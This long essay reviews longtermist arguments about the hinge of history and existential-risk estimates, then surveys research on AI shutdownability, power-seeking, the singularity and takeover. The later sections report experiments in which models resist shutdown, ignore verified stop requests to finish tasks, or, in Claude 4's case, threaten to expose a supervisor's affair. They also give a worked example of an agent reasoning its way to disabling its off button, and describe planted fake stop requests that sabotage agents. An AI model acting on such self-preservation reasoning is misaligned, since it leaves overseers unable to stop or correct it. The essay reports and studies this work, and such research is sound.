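Whether a donor should wait depends partly on how today's opportunities compare with later ones. In 2011 Derek Parfit wrote that "We live during the hinge of history", meaning that the next few centuries will decide whether humanity survives and spreads through the galaxy. If he was right, a donor who waits too long could miss the most important opportunities. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), MacAskill tried to make the claim precise enough to guide donors and concluded that it was probably false. He had made a similar case on the EA Forum in 2019.

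MacAskill described two views that could support Parfit's view. On the time-of-perils view, a name taken from the astronomer Carl Sagan, existential risk is high now because people have learnt to make weapons that could kill everyone, and it will become very low if humanity survives this period. On the value lock-in view, someone will soon invent a technology that lets the people alive at the time impose their values on the rest of history. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on the dangers of AI, expected that technology to be greater-than-human AI.

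### MacAskill's case against the hinge

MacAskill defined a time's influence as the expected good someone can do then by spending a given sum directly instead of investing it. He stated the hinge claim as the view that people alive today are among the most influential of the astronomical number who will ever live. He chose this definition because money invested at 5% a year grows 17,000-fold in 200 years, so a longtermist should invest unless present opportunities are exceptional.

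His main argument concerns how likely the claim is before looking at the evidence. If you knew nothing about yourself, you should think you were equally likely to be anyone in the population, so your chance of being among the 100 funniest people in Scotland would be 100 in 5.4 million. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt three royal flushes in a row. If only 100 trillion are to come, it is one in 100 million.

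People sometimes have good reason to believe very unlikely things. Any order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of one in $10^{68}$, yet we believe what we see when someone deals it. MacAskill thought the hinge claim was more like finding the pack in perfect order, which suggests that nobody shuffled it. He thought an error in reasoning was the more likely explanation for belief in the claim, because present events are more vivid than distant ones and people who want more work on extinction have a motive to believe that the danger is high. To raise a probability from one in 100 million to one in ten, the evidence must be about 10 million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A randomised trial with a p-value of 0.05 gives a factor of about 3, and the case for the hinge consists of informal arguments.

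MacAskill also argued from past experience. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, thought slavery natural, and knew nothing of most extinction risks. Even in 1970, scientists had not yet developed the idea of nuclear winter, and there was little anyone could do about AI. Gains in knowledge and moral understanding have made each generation better at using money to do good, so he expected later generations to be better at it than we are.

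MacAskill thought the best argument that we live at an unusually influential time was that rapid growth cannot last. If the economy grew at 2% a year for 10,000 years, there would be $10^{19}$ economies the size of today's for every atom in the galaxy. We therefore live in a rare period of fast invention, when someone is more likely to discover a decisive technology. He accepted that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years. But this is no reason to favour the present century over the next few, so a donor might still do better to invest and give later.

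### Mogensen's reply

MacAskill's version of the claim assumes that humanity will settle the stars. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, pointed out that if we knew this version to be true, we would know that extinction was not coming and would have no urgent reason to prevent it. Parfit meant nearly the opposite when he called this humanity's "most dangerous and decisive period". The obvious fix is to assume only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, but MacAskill's argument from probabilities then fails.

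Let $N$ be the number of people who are alive now or will live later, in millions. For a known $N$, the chance of being among the million most influential is $1/N$. Someone unsure of $N$ should use the average of that chance, $E(1/N)$, which is not the same as $1/E(N)$. Small populations dominate the first quantity and large ones dominate the second. If there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, then

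$$E(1/N) \ge 0.1 \times \frac{1}{7{,}700} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{-5}.$$

This starting probability is about one in 77,000, thirteen orders of magnitude above MacAskill's lower figure. The evidence would still have to favour the claim by a factor of about 8,600 to make it 10% likely. For a whole generation, the starting probability is much higher. If this generation is the last, it is the most influential of those remaining, so a 10% chance of extinction gives the hinge claim at least a 10% chance before any further evidence.

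Mogensen also thought MacAskill's distinction between spending and investing was unclear. MacAskill counts recruiting altruists as investment, yet he seems to count lasting changes in a society's values as direct spending. If investing means using resources for a distant payoff, nearly everything a longtermist does is investing. The historical trend also concerns only direct spending. If the value of investment had always equalled that of direct spending, with both doubling every century, the trend would give no reason to save. Mogensen thought we first needed a clearer idea of what living at the hinge of history would mean, and he did not claim to show that we do.

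### If the risk never falls

MacAskill had noted that if the risk of extinction stays high indefinitely, humanity cannot expect a long future, and reducing the risk loses its enormous value. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, worked this out in a series of models, beginning with one he took from Ord. Suppose that every century humanity survives is worth $v$ and that each carries the same risk $r$ of extinction. The future is then worth

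$$v\left[(1-r) + (1-r)^2 + (1-r)^3 + \dots\right] = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}.$$

If the risk is 20% per century, close to Ord's estimate of one in six by 2100, the future is worth only $4v$, compared with $999v$ if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction $f$, from $r$ to $(1-f)r$, and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by $fr$. Surviving it is worth $v$ for the century itself plus $v(1-r)/r$ for the rest of the future, which adds up to $v/r$. The benefit is therefore

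$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv.$$

The benefit of cutting risk by a given proportion does not depend on the level of risk. If the risk is 20%, cutting it by a tenth raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries, so the benefit is $0.02 \times 5v = 0.1v$. If the risk is 2%, the same proportional cut adds only 0.2 percentage points, but survival is worth 50 centuries, so the benefit is again $0.1v$. Removing this century's risk entirely adds just one century's worth of value.

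Reducing the risk by a fixed amount is worth less when the risk is higher. A reduction of one percentage point is worth $0.05v$ when the risk is 20% and $0.5v$ when it is 2%. People who want more work on extinction often argue that the danger is great, but in this model that argument either makes no difference or weakens their case.

With ten billion people alive, $0.1v$ is still 100 billion years of life. Thorstad disputed the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, but he accepted that it could be quite valuable. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $100 spent on AI safety lowers the risk of catastrophe by $10^{-12}$. If survival is worth five centuries of ten billion lives each, that saves 0.05 lives, twice as many as $100 spent on bednets. On the same assumptions, asteroid detection and pandemic preparedness save less than a hundred-thousandth of a life per $100. Under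 the constant-risk model, then, AI safety is the only one of their three examples that still beats bednets, and it does so narrowly.

Thorstad then assumed that each century is worth more than the one before, which makes the future more valuable. The table gives the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk.

| Value of a century | Risk of 20% | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | $0.1v$ | $0.1v$ | $0.1v$ |
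| Grows in proportion to time | $0.5v$ | $5v$ | $50v$ |
| Grows with the square of time | $4.5v$ | $495v$ | $49{,}950v$ |
| Grows with the cube of time | $60.5v$ | $73{,}505v$ | 75 million $v$ |

Growth raises the value enormously if the risk is low, but much less if it is high. Cubic growth corresponds roughly to settling space in all directions, as in Tarsney's model, but here it starts immediately, and any delay would lower the figures. Even cutting the risk by a tenth in *every* century, from 20% to 18%, is worth only $0.56v$ if the value of a century is constant.

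### A short period of danger

The time-of-perils hypothesis changes the result. Suppose the risk stays at $r$ for $N$ centuries, including this one, and then falls permanently to a much lower level $r_l$. The safe future is worth $V_{\text{safe}} = v(1-r_l)/r_l$, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction $f$ is worth

$$fv\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + f\,r\,(1-r)^{N-1}\,V_{\text{safe}}.$$

The first term is the gain during the dangerous centuries, which can never exceed $v$. The rest is the extra chance of reaching the safe future, multiplied by its value. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in each later century, the safe future is worth $9{,}999v$. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, adds two percentage points to the chance of reaching that future. The cut is therefore worth about $200v$, 2,000 times as much as under constant risk.

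| Later risk per century | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2v$ | $1.6v$ | $0.9v$ | $0.4v$ | $0.1v$ |
| 0.1% | $20v$ | $16v$ | $8.3v$ | $2.8v$ | $0.4v$ |
| 0.01% | $200v$ | $160v$ | $82v$ | $26.9v$ | $3v$ |

Reducing the risk is worth far less if the danger lasts too long. Thorstad compared someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces that chance every day for a year. The first person has good reason to spend heavily on staying alive, but the second will almost certainly die whatever she does and might as well enjoy the time she has.

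Pessimism about risk can strengthen the case for reducing it if the danger is temporary. If only this century is dangerous, the gain from a proportional cut is ten times as large at a risk of 20% as at 2%. If the danger lasts $N$ centuries, the cut raises the chance of reaching safety most when the risk is $1/N$ per century, which is 20% for a five-century period. At higher levels, humanity is too likely to die out before it becomes safe. Ord can therefore consistently believe that the present risk is high and that reducing it is enormously valuable, provided that the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. MacAskill's concession that the hinge may lie within the next few thousand years doesn't make the danger short enough, because at 20% per century hardly any civilisation would last that long.

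### Why the risk might fall

Sagan and Parfit argued that the danger would fall once humanity settled other planets. Settlement would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts the total natural risk over the next century at about one in 10,000, so removing it would hardly change his overall estimate of one in six. He attributes most of that risk to human inventions, especially AI. Thorstad found it hard to believe that a superintelligent machine could take over the Earth and then find itself "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". Settlements many light years apart would have years of warning, but they are millennia away, and on pessimistic estimates humanity will not survive that long.

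Another hope is that humanity will become wiser. Ord compared it to an adolescent who may learn patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad asked how this could lower the risk enough. A united world would consider everyone's safety, whereas a national government considers mainly that of its own citizens. But some countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so unity would make survival at most twenty times more important to their governments. Even if that cut the risk twentyfold, from 20% to 1%, the value in the table is only $2v$. Governments could also become more patient, for instance by setting up citizens' assemblies to represent future generations, but Thorstad doubted that voters would accept a government much more patient than themselves.

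Economic growth might lower the risk if richer societies spend more on safety. Thorstad thought Aschenbrenner's 2020 model of this effect was one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but he objected that it makes consumption the source of danger, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technology. He also argued that safety research can be dangerous, since a method for deflecting asteroids could be used to aim them at the Earth, and that real governments do not choose the best policy, partly because each country would rather let others pay for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later version answers the first objection by making risk rise directly with technology, but it still assumes an ideal planner.

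For people who worry about AI, the most important reason to expect the danger to pass is AI itself. If a single superintelligent system, or whoever controlled it, governed civilisation and could prevent every later catastrophe, the dangerous period would end within decades of the system's invention. AI would then explain both the high risk now and the low risk later. Thorstad mentioned this argument in a footnote and set it aside as too complicated for one paper, so his case against the time of perils hypothesis doesn't address the hypothesis's most important defence. He returned to part of the question in later work on the singularity. But a power strong enough to keep risk near zero forever might itself be the permanent tyranny that longtermists want to avoid.

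### Three alleged mistakes

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad applied similar reasoning to published estimates. He accepted the total view and expected value for the sake of argument and disputed only the figures. *Ethics* published a later version, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, in 2024.

The first mistake he lists is confusing the risk over all of history with the risk in one century. Bostrom's claim that a $10^{-8}$ reduction in existential risk is worth 100 million lives holds if the reduction raises the chance that humanity survives for the whole billion years that Earth stays habitable. But to have even a $10^{-8}$ chance of surviving ten million centuries at a constant risk, humanity must keep the risk below about two in a million per century, a hundred thousand times lower than pessimists think it is now. If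 the risk is 20% in every century and someone lowers only this century's risk by $10^{-8}$, the gain at Bostrom's one billion lives per century is $10^{-8} \times 5 \times 10^{9} = 50$ lives.

Later generations would have to cooperate, and nobody alive now can make them. If one generation runs a 10% risk, about 100,000 others would have to run no risk to bring the average down to one in a million.

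Thorstad's other two charges are that estimates ignore background risk (the dangers an intervention does not affect) and population dynamics (how populations grow and shrink). He illustrated background risk with a pandemic study that Greaves and MacAskill had used, *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017). Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that spending $250 billion would cut the risk of extinction from biological weapons and accidents by 1%, and that humanity, if it avoided such an extinction, would continue at ten billion people for a million years, or $10^{16}$ years of life. If the biological risk is 2% per century, the benefit is $10^{16} \times 0.02 \times 0.01 = 2 \times 10^{12}$ years of life, at a cost of about 12.5 cents each.

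Now add a total risk of 20% per century. Let $b$ be the biological part and $10^{12}$ the years of life in a century. If the spending lowers $b$ by 1% in every century, it adds

$$10^{12} \times \frac{0.01b}{r(r-0.01b)} \approx 5 \times 10^{9}$$

years of life, at $50 each. If it lowers the risk only in this century, the gain is $10^{12} \times 0.01b/r = 10^{9}$ years, at $250 each. The two corrections together make the intervention 2,000 times less cost-effective. Thorstad's benchmark for bednets and similar programmes was about $100 per year of life.

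| Basis of the biological risk estimate | Risk per century | Original cost per year of life | With 20% total risk | Also counting only this century's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of conference participants | 0.5–2% | $0.125–0.50 | $50–200 | $250–1,000 |
| Accidents and misuse in pathogen research | 0.00016–0.008% | $31–1,600 | $12,500–625,000 | $60,000–3.1 million |
| Extrapolation from past wars and terrorism | 0.005–0.014% | $18–50 | $7,100–20,000 | $35,000–100,000 |

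All three risk estimates are rough. In the second, Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that one in 10,000 pandemics caused by such research would end civilisation, a figure they called "somewhat arbitrary". Thorstad's corrections matter less to a government than to a donor choosing between charities. Many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars, so on the survey's risk figures the $250 billion would still be worth spending.

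The complaint about population dynamics is that longtermists count how many people a region could support, not how many are likely to live there. Birth rates in most rich countries are too low to replace the population. According to Thorstad, the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears projected that if the world settles at 1.66 births per woman, only another 20 to 30 billion people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. MacAskill had imagined $5 \times 10^{16}$ future people. Using 20 to 30 billion in Greaves and MacAskill's AI estimate gives 0.02–0.03 lives saved per $100, about the same as for bednets, and somewhat fewer once later risks are included.

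Thorstad also adjusted Tarsney's model of space settlement. If settlers take a thousand years to fill one planet before moving five light years to the next, they advance at 0.5% of the speed of light instead of 10%. The yearly rate of cancelling events must then be below about one in 69,000, rather than one in 7,400, to match the health grant.

Projections over many centuries are uncertain, and Thorstad invited readers to doubt them. Small groups with high birth rates might eventually reverse the decline, although he noted that their rates are falling too. He also acknowledged that digital minds might spread much faster than humans. If so, the fate of digital minds could matter more than preventing human extinction, though he left that for readers to judge.

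### How much confidence is enough

Defenders of work on existential risk replied mostly outside the journals. In an EA Forum thread, *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David*, Trammell wrote in May 2025 that every important argument in Thorstad's papers against longtermism "was refuted pretty unambiguously before it was written". He has a point about novelty, since Ord had already presented the constant-risk model and MacAskill had stated its main lesson. But that does not refute Thorstad's corrections to particular estimates that had assumed, without argument, that later centuries would be safe.

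A more specific reply is that nobody should be certain the risk will stay high. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving a billion years. The post also cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thought Stern's figure of 0.1% a year was at least ten times too high. Someone who finds 0.1% and 0.01% equally credible should expect humanity to last about 5,500 years, as if the yearly risk were about 0.018%. As in Tarsney's model, the lower risk contributes most of the average lifespan.

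In the constant-risk model, a proportional cut in risk is worth $fv$ at every level of risk, so averaging over possible levels does not change its value. Averaging matters a great deal if later risk may differ from present risk. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the risk will stay at 20% forever and thinks there is a 10% chance that it will fall to 0.01% after this century. A 10% cut now is worth about $0.9 \times 0.1v + 0.1 \times 200v \approx 20v$. Even 1% confidence in the fall makes the cut worth about $2v$, twenty times its constant-risk value.

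The pandemic example shows how confident a donor must be that risk will fall after this century. The calculation uses Thorstad's figures and assumes that the spending reduces only this century's risk. It then considers a future in which total risk falls to 0.01% per century and the population stays at ten billion for up to a million years. On the survey's risk estimates, the donor must give that future a probability of 0.1% to 0.7% for the spending to match his benchmark of $100 per year of life. On the estimates from wars and terrorism, the required probability is 28% to 79%. On the lowest estimate for pathogen research, the spending would miss the benchmark even if that future were certain, because a year of life would still cost about $2,500.

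Thorstad described the usual reasons for expecting safety as inconclusive, so his objections to them could hardly justify a probability below 0.1%, but they could easily persuade someone to reject 28%. A donor considering pandemics therefore needs a better estimate of the present biological risk as well as a view about the distant future. At a constant population of ten billion, the AI estimate exceeds the one for bednets even without the time of perils, but only by a factor of two. That advantage disappears if $1 billion removes less than half a per cent of the risk, rather than the 1% that Greaves and MacAskill guessed.

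## Research on advanced AI at the institute, 2021–2025

The longtermist case for AI safety rested on guesses about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and by 2020 the Global Priorities Institute had done little to improve them. The institute later wrote a separate agenda, *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, which called AI "a new focus area" and invited arguments against the risks as well as for them. In November 2024, AI became one of the four sections of the institute's *Philosophy Research Agenda*. That section takes up seven of the agenda's 45 pages of questions. AI takes up about a quarter of those pages if the ones on digital minds, which are in the section on mind and value, are included.

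Neither agenda made research on advanced AI depend on longtermism. If AI may soon change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, people with many different moral views have a reason to study it. The Global Priorities Institute's separate agendas for economics and psychology also covered AI. When the institute announced them, a commenter objected that decisions about dangerous technology depend more on institutions and politics than on individual psychology. The commenter thought effective altruists had come late to AI governance partly because they undervalued the social sciences outside economics.

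Researchers outside the founding posts drove the change. The Global Priorities Institute lists 13 works on risks from AI by its staff and their co-authors. Adam Bales and Elliott Thornley each wrote or co-wrote four, and David Thorstad and Bradford Saad each wrote or co-wrote two. Greaves is the only one of the three philosophers who held the first core posts to appear on the list, as a co-author of one paper.

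### Why an ordinary agent cares about its off switch

If an AI system misbehaves, people could turn it off. Thornley's shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Nate Soares and colleagues posed a broader version in 2015 and proved an early result about it.

Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) contains a more general theorem, which Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates before criticising it. An agent can leave the button alone, try to stop anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Each action gives a different chance of shutdown. Thornley assumes that the agent:

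- has preferences that do not depend on which other options are available;
- has transitive preferences;
- prefers a higher chance of whatever it likes better;
- does not mind moving probability between prospects it is indifferent between;
- plans by predicting its own later choices;
- cares about the results of tampering with the button, and not about the tampering itself.

Under these conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, while one that prefers what it expects after shutdown will reliably try to get the button pressed.

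Suppose an agent expects to achieve 10 units of its goal if it stays on and 2 if it shuts down now. If it does nothing, its shutdown button has a 50% chance of being pressed, so the agent expects 6 units. If interfering cuts that chance to 10%, it expects 9.2. If helping raises the chance to 90%, it expects 2.8. The agent therefore interferes, even though it has no fear of death and its only goal is the one its designers gave it. If the 10 and the 2 are swapped, it tries to get itself shut down, perhaps by behaving badly on purpose.

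An exactly indifferent agent would do neither, but small changes can break that indifference. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a short run in which it collects five coins and a long one in which it collects eight. If it likes coins, adding one coin to the long run would make it prefer that run. Designers would have to balance every such pair exactly and keep them balanced as the agent learnt more.

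### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley's solution drops economists' usual assumption that a rational agent either prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them. An agent with incomplete preferences can lack a preference between two options and still lack one after a small improvement to either. In the example above, the extra coin would then change nothing.

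Thornley proposed training agents to have preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, and none between trajectories of different lengths. He calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. Preference is defined by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

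That may sound like an agent that tosses a coin over whether to obey. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, replied that an agent in the real world never chooses between certain trajectories. Each of its actions leads to many possible lengths with different probabilities, and there POST has a different effect. Together with some further conditions, it implies a rule called Neutrality+. If options $X$ and $Y$ both give some chance to each of the same set of lengths, the agent chooses $X$ whenever

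$$\sum_{l} u(X \mid l) > \sum_{l} u(Y \mid l),$$

where $u(X \mid l)$ is the expected utility of $X$ if the run has length $l$. The probabilities of the lengths have dropped out of the formula.

For example, an agent's work might be worth 2 if its run is short and 6 if it is long, with an even chance of each. Disabling the button would take effort worth 1 and make a long run 99% likely, leaving the agent with 1 from a short run or 5 from a long one. An ordinary agent compares expected values of 4 and 4.96 and disables the button. A neutral agent compares $2 + 6 = 8$ with $1 + 5 = 6$ and does its work without disabling the button. It acts as a person might if they were sure they could not affect when they would die.

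The rule is silent when one option makes some length impossible, though few real actions would do that with certainty.

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) argues that many writers were wrong to infer that advanced AI, being hard to exploit, would behave as if it maximised expected utility. The inference draws on an old objection to agents with gaps in their preferences, which is that others can exploit them. Suppose an agent prefers a good car to the same car with a dent, and has no preference between either of them and a boat. It might swap the good car for the boat, then the boat for the dented car, and end up with something worse than it started with. But the agent can avoid this by remembering what it gave up and refusing any swap that would leave it with something worse, without forming a preference between the boat and either car. Bales's argument matters to Thornley because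 agents that satisfy POST cannot be maximising the expected value of a single utility function.

### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley's idea is unusual among proposals in this area because people can test it on small systems. He and Alexander Roman, with three co-authors, designed a reward that pays less for repeating the same length of run. An agent plays a series of identical games. In game $i$, its reward for a coin worth $c$ is

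$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\left(\frac{c}{m}\right).$$

Here $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1, $a$ is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length of game, $k$ is the number of lengths available, and $m$ is the most the agent could have collected in a game of this length. With $\lambda$ at 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has played two long games gets 0.9 times the basic reward for a third long game and 1.11 times the basic reward for a short one. The agent can't alternate between lengths because it cannot remember earlier games. Thornley and colleagues proved that the best policy is to choose each length at random with equal probability and then collect as much as possible in the time available.

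Thornley and colleagues tested this on boards of squares. On one board, a game lasts four moves unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more, and coins worth 1, 2 and 3 lie in different places. The ideal agent presses the button half the time, taking the coin worth 2 in short games and the one worth 3 in long games. Simple agents learnt to do roughly this, and needed few more games than agents trained in the normal way. Thornley and colleagues first released these results in June 2024, under the name Incomplete Preferences Proposal, and published them in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

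The first agents were tested on the boards they had trained on, so they might just have memorised them. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 boards and tested them on 200 with new designs. They measured usefulness, the share of available coins an agent collected given the length of the game, and neutrality, which with two possible lengths runs from 0 (always choosing the same one) to 1 (choosing each equally often). Agents trained with two standard learning algorithms scored 0.74 and 0.75 on usefulness and 0.75 and 0.77 on neutrality. An agent that chose one length 21% of the time would also score about 0.75 on neutrality, so these agents were some way from an even split. They collected 11% and 18% more of the available coins than agents trained with the ordinary reward, perhaps because choosing randomly kept them from fitting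 the training boards too closely.

Cullen and colleagues also trained language models, which read a description of a board and picked one of five courses of action. One reached a usefulness of 1.0 and a neutrality of 0.96. Choosing between lengths in a described game is still far from leaving a real off switch alone, so a later version of the study added a situation unlike the training, in which a model could pay a cost to influence when shutdown occurs. The models were two small open ones, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Cullen and colleagues reported these results:

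| | Qwen, without the training | Qwen, with it | Llama, without the training | Llama, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

This is the most relevant evidence for the proposal so far, and it is mixed. A neutral agent would never accept a cost to interfere with its off switch, but the trained models still did so with a probability of 0.23 to 0.30. The training evidently carried over only partly to a new kind of problem, and an operator cannot rely on a model that interferes this often.

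### Is the problem as hard as Thornley thinks?

One of the two objections in Thorstad's 2026 paper is that Thornley's theorem leaves out the request to shut down. Thorstad's dog wants to eat something disgusting on a walk, but drops it when told to, so its preference depends on whether anyone has asked. An AI system that receives an urgent request to shut down likewise learns that people think it is about to do great harm. If it cares at all about human wishes, it may then prefer to stop. Arguing from the theorem to a catastrophe requires assuming that emphatic warnings would not change what the system does, and Thorstad says that nobody has properly defended that assumption.

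His other objection is that neutral agents achieve less. On a board where games last two moves, or five if the agent presses a button, an ordinary agent presses it and collects every coin. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins are out of reach. Cullen and colleagues knew this and chose their measure of usefulness accordingly, because they want to avoid agents that always extend their own run. The board exaggerates the loss, since neutral agents do not randomise in this way outside such games, but some loss remains. In the example of the disabled button, the neutral agent gets 4 instead of 4.96, a loss of about a fifth. Whether neutrality is worth that loss depends on how often agents would otherwise resist shutdown.

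Researchers tested in 2025 and 2026 whether AI models resist being shut down. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88–95% of runs. Telling the models to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found that telling three leading models exactly how to comply removed the resistance. Thorstad, who discusses the study by Schlatter and colleagues, concluded that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions.

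Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, ran a harder test in *ShutdownMod* (2026). They took records of software tasks, inserted a request to stop at ten points in each, and let the model check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its authorised operator. They ran 63,000 such tests on seven models. Between 0.8% and 3.6% of responses failed to comply, depending on the set of tasks. The highest rate for any one model was 11.7%, for the open model Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks. When the models had no way to check the request, Qwen's rate was 47.5%, and the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 0% to 23%.

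So making the source of a request clear helps a great deal, as Thorstad would expect, but it doesn't solve the problem. In sessions recorded from real developers, 61% of the failures came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. The models' most common stated reason in those sessions was that the task came first. On Terminal-Bench 2, it was that the request looked suspicious, and few of the models that gave this reason had used the check. A model's stated reason may not be its real one, but a preference for finishing the job is enough for Thornley's theorem to apply.

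Biyani and colleagues also hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models had to read. Without the signature check, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored a genuine request, stopped in response to 26 of 32 fake ones. Qwen ignored all of them. An agent that always stops when told to is therefore easy to sabotage, so a good agent has to judge who is asking.

These tests show that models sometimes put a task above an operator's instruction. None involved anything close to a catastrophe, the case Thorstad cares about, so they cannot show that a model would put its task first while people were begging it to stop.

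### Whether capable agents tend to seek power

Thornley's theorem is about a button, but Alexander Turner and colleagues had tried in 2021 to show more broadly that agents with a wide range of goals would find it useful to gain power. Joe Carlsmith's argument for AI risk, which philosophers often discuss, relies on a similar idea. If most goals lead a misaligned system to seek power over humans, engineers can't avoid the danger just by choosing a different goal. Thorstad criticised this reasoning in a working paper for the institute, *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), and returned to the subject in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

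In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut itself down for good. Each room contains several places, and each place has a reward, as does being off. If being off is worth 3 and no place is worth more than 2, the agent shuts down. Swapping the 3 with the reward of a place in the right-hand room where the agent can stay makes it go right instead. Because the rooms contain several places and being off is a single state, at least as many ways of rearranging the rewards favour entering a room as favour shutting down. Turner and colleagues proved that this holds generally for actions that keep more options open. They conjectured that agents which care enough about the future would also tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

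Thorstad accepted the mathematics but disputed the conclusions drawn from it. He argued that an agent acts on the values it has, so we learn little by counting the other values it might have had unless training is about as likely to produce one set of values as another. A related theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar explicitly assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. Thorstad replied that learning doesn't work like this. For example, someone who has learnt not to steal goats and garden snakes won't steal an albino snake just because she has never seen one before.

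He also showed how easily the count changes if the off state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent can only do things like count sheep and from which it can never return. Dreamland contains more options than either room, so by the same theorem most arrangements of rewards favour going there. If a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland is as good as being off, the number of states is not a guide to what it would do. This seems to me his best argument, and it is hard to see how a theorem that only counts arrangements could withstand it.

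Finding power useful is also very different from taking it from everyone else. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he has other goals too. The argument for catastrophe requires agents that want power so much, and care so little about people, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

Thorstad's evidence that AI systems have competing goals is weaker than his logic. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give every living person tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer in conversation is a poor guide to its behaviour as an agent with a task and tools. In an experiment that Thorstad himself describes in his paper on shutdown, Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to switch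 it off and was having an affair, and it threatened to expose him. One staged case doesn't establish that such behaviour is common, but it shows that a model can know the right answer and not act on it.

### The singularity hypothesis

Thorstad's other sceptical paper, *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, began as a working paper in 2022. The hypothesis is that self-improving AI systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Thorstad argued that this requires implausible assumptions about growth. Good ideas tend to get harder to find, and a process with many steps can't go faster than its slowest one, so better AI researchers won't necessarily produce ever faster progress.

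A simple model shows where the disagreement lies. Let $I$ be the ability of the best AI system, and suppose it does all the research on its successors, so that

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = c\,I^{\varphi}.$$

If $\varphi$ is below 1, the growth rate falls over time, even though AI is doing the research. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential. Progress keeps accelerating, as the hypothesis requires, only if $\varphi$ is above 1. If ideas become harder to find or experiments are slow, $\varphi$ is lower.

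By October 2026, Biyani and colleagues had tested seven different models as software agents. Writing and testing code is a large part of building AI, so it has become harder to doubt that AI could contribute to its own development. But rapid progress does not show what $\varphi$ is, because companies have also been adding chips, money and staff, which could make capabilities rise quickly at any value of $\varphi$. The test is whether progress speeds up by more than the extra resources explain as AI takes over more of the research. The hypothesis predicts that it will, but Thorstad's paper gives reasons to expect otherwise.

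Even a correct refutation would leave much of the case for AI safety in place. Greaves and MacAskill's examples involved a system that takes over, or a regime that uses AI to entrench itself, and neither scenario requires AI's intelligence to multiply within months. A slower rise would give people more time to notice and fix problems, though.

### AI takeover and digital minds

Bales (2024) took a narrower approach to takeover in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*. Bales wrote that philosophers are often poorly placed to say how likely it is, since that depends on future technology. But they can say what it would mean for AI to gain power and for people to lose it, and what would have to be true for the first to lead to the second. For example, a system that runs a country's electricity grid has a great deal of power, but people have lost theirs only if they can't take back control. Carlsmith's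 argument depends on the step from power-seeking systems to the disempowerment of all humanity, so anyone who accepts its earlier steps can still reasonably ask for evidence on this one.

The institute's other main interest in AI was whether it might matter morally. Digital minds are AI systems with experiences or interests of their own. The 2024 agenda says that there is no plan for living alongside them, and that if people made very many and mistreated even a small share, the harm would be enormous. It also says that software that can easily copy itself could win elections by creating more voters, and that a system with superhuman persuasive ability could gain too much influence. But restricting what such minds may say, or whether they may copy themselves, might be unjust.

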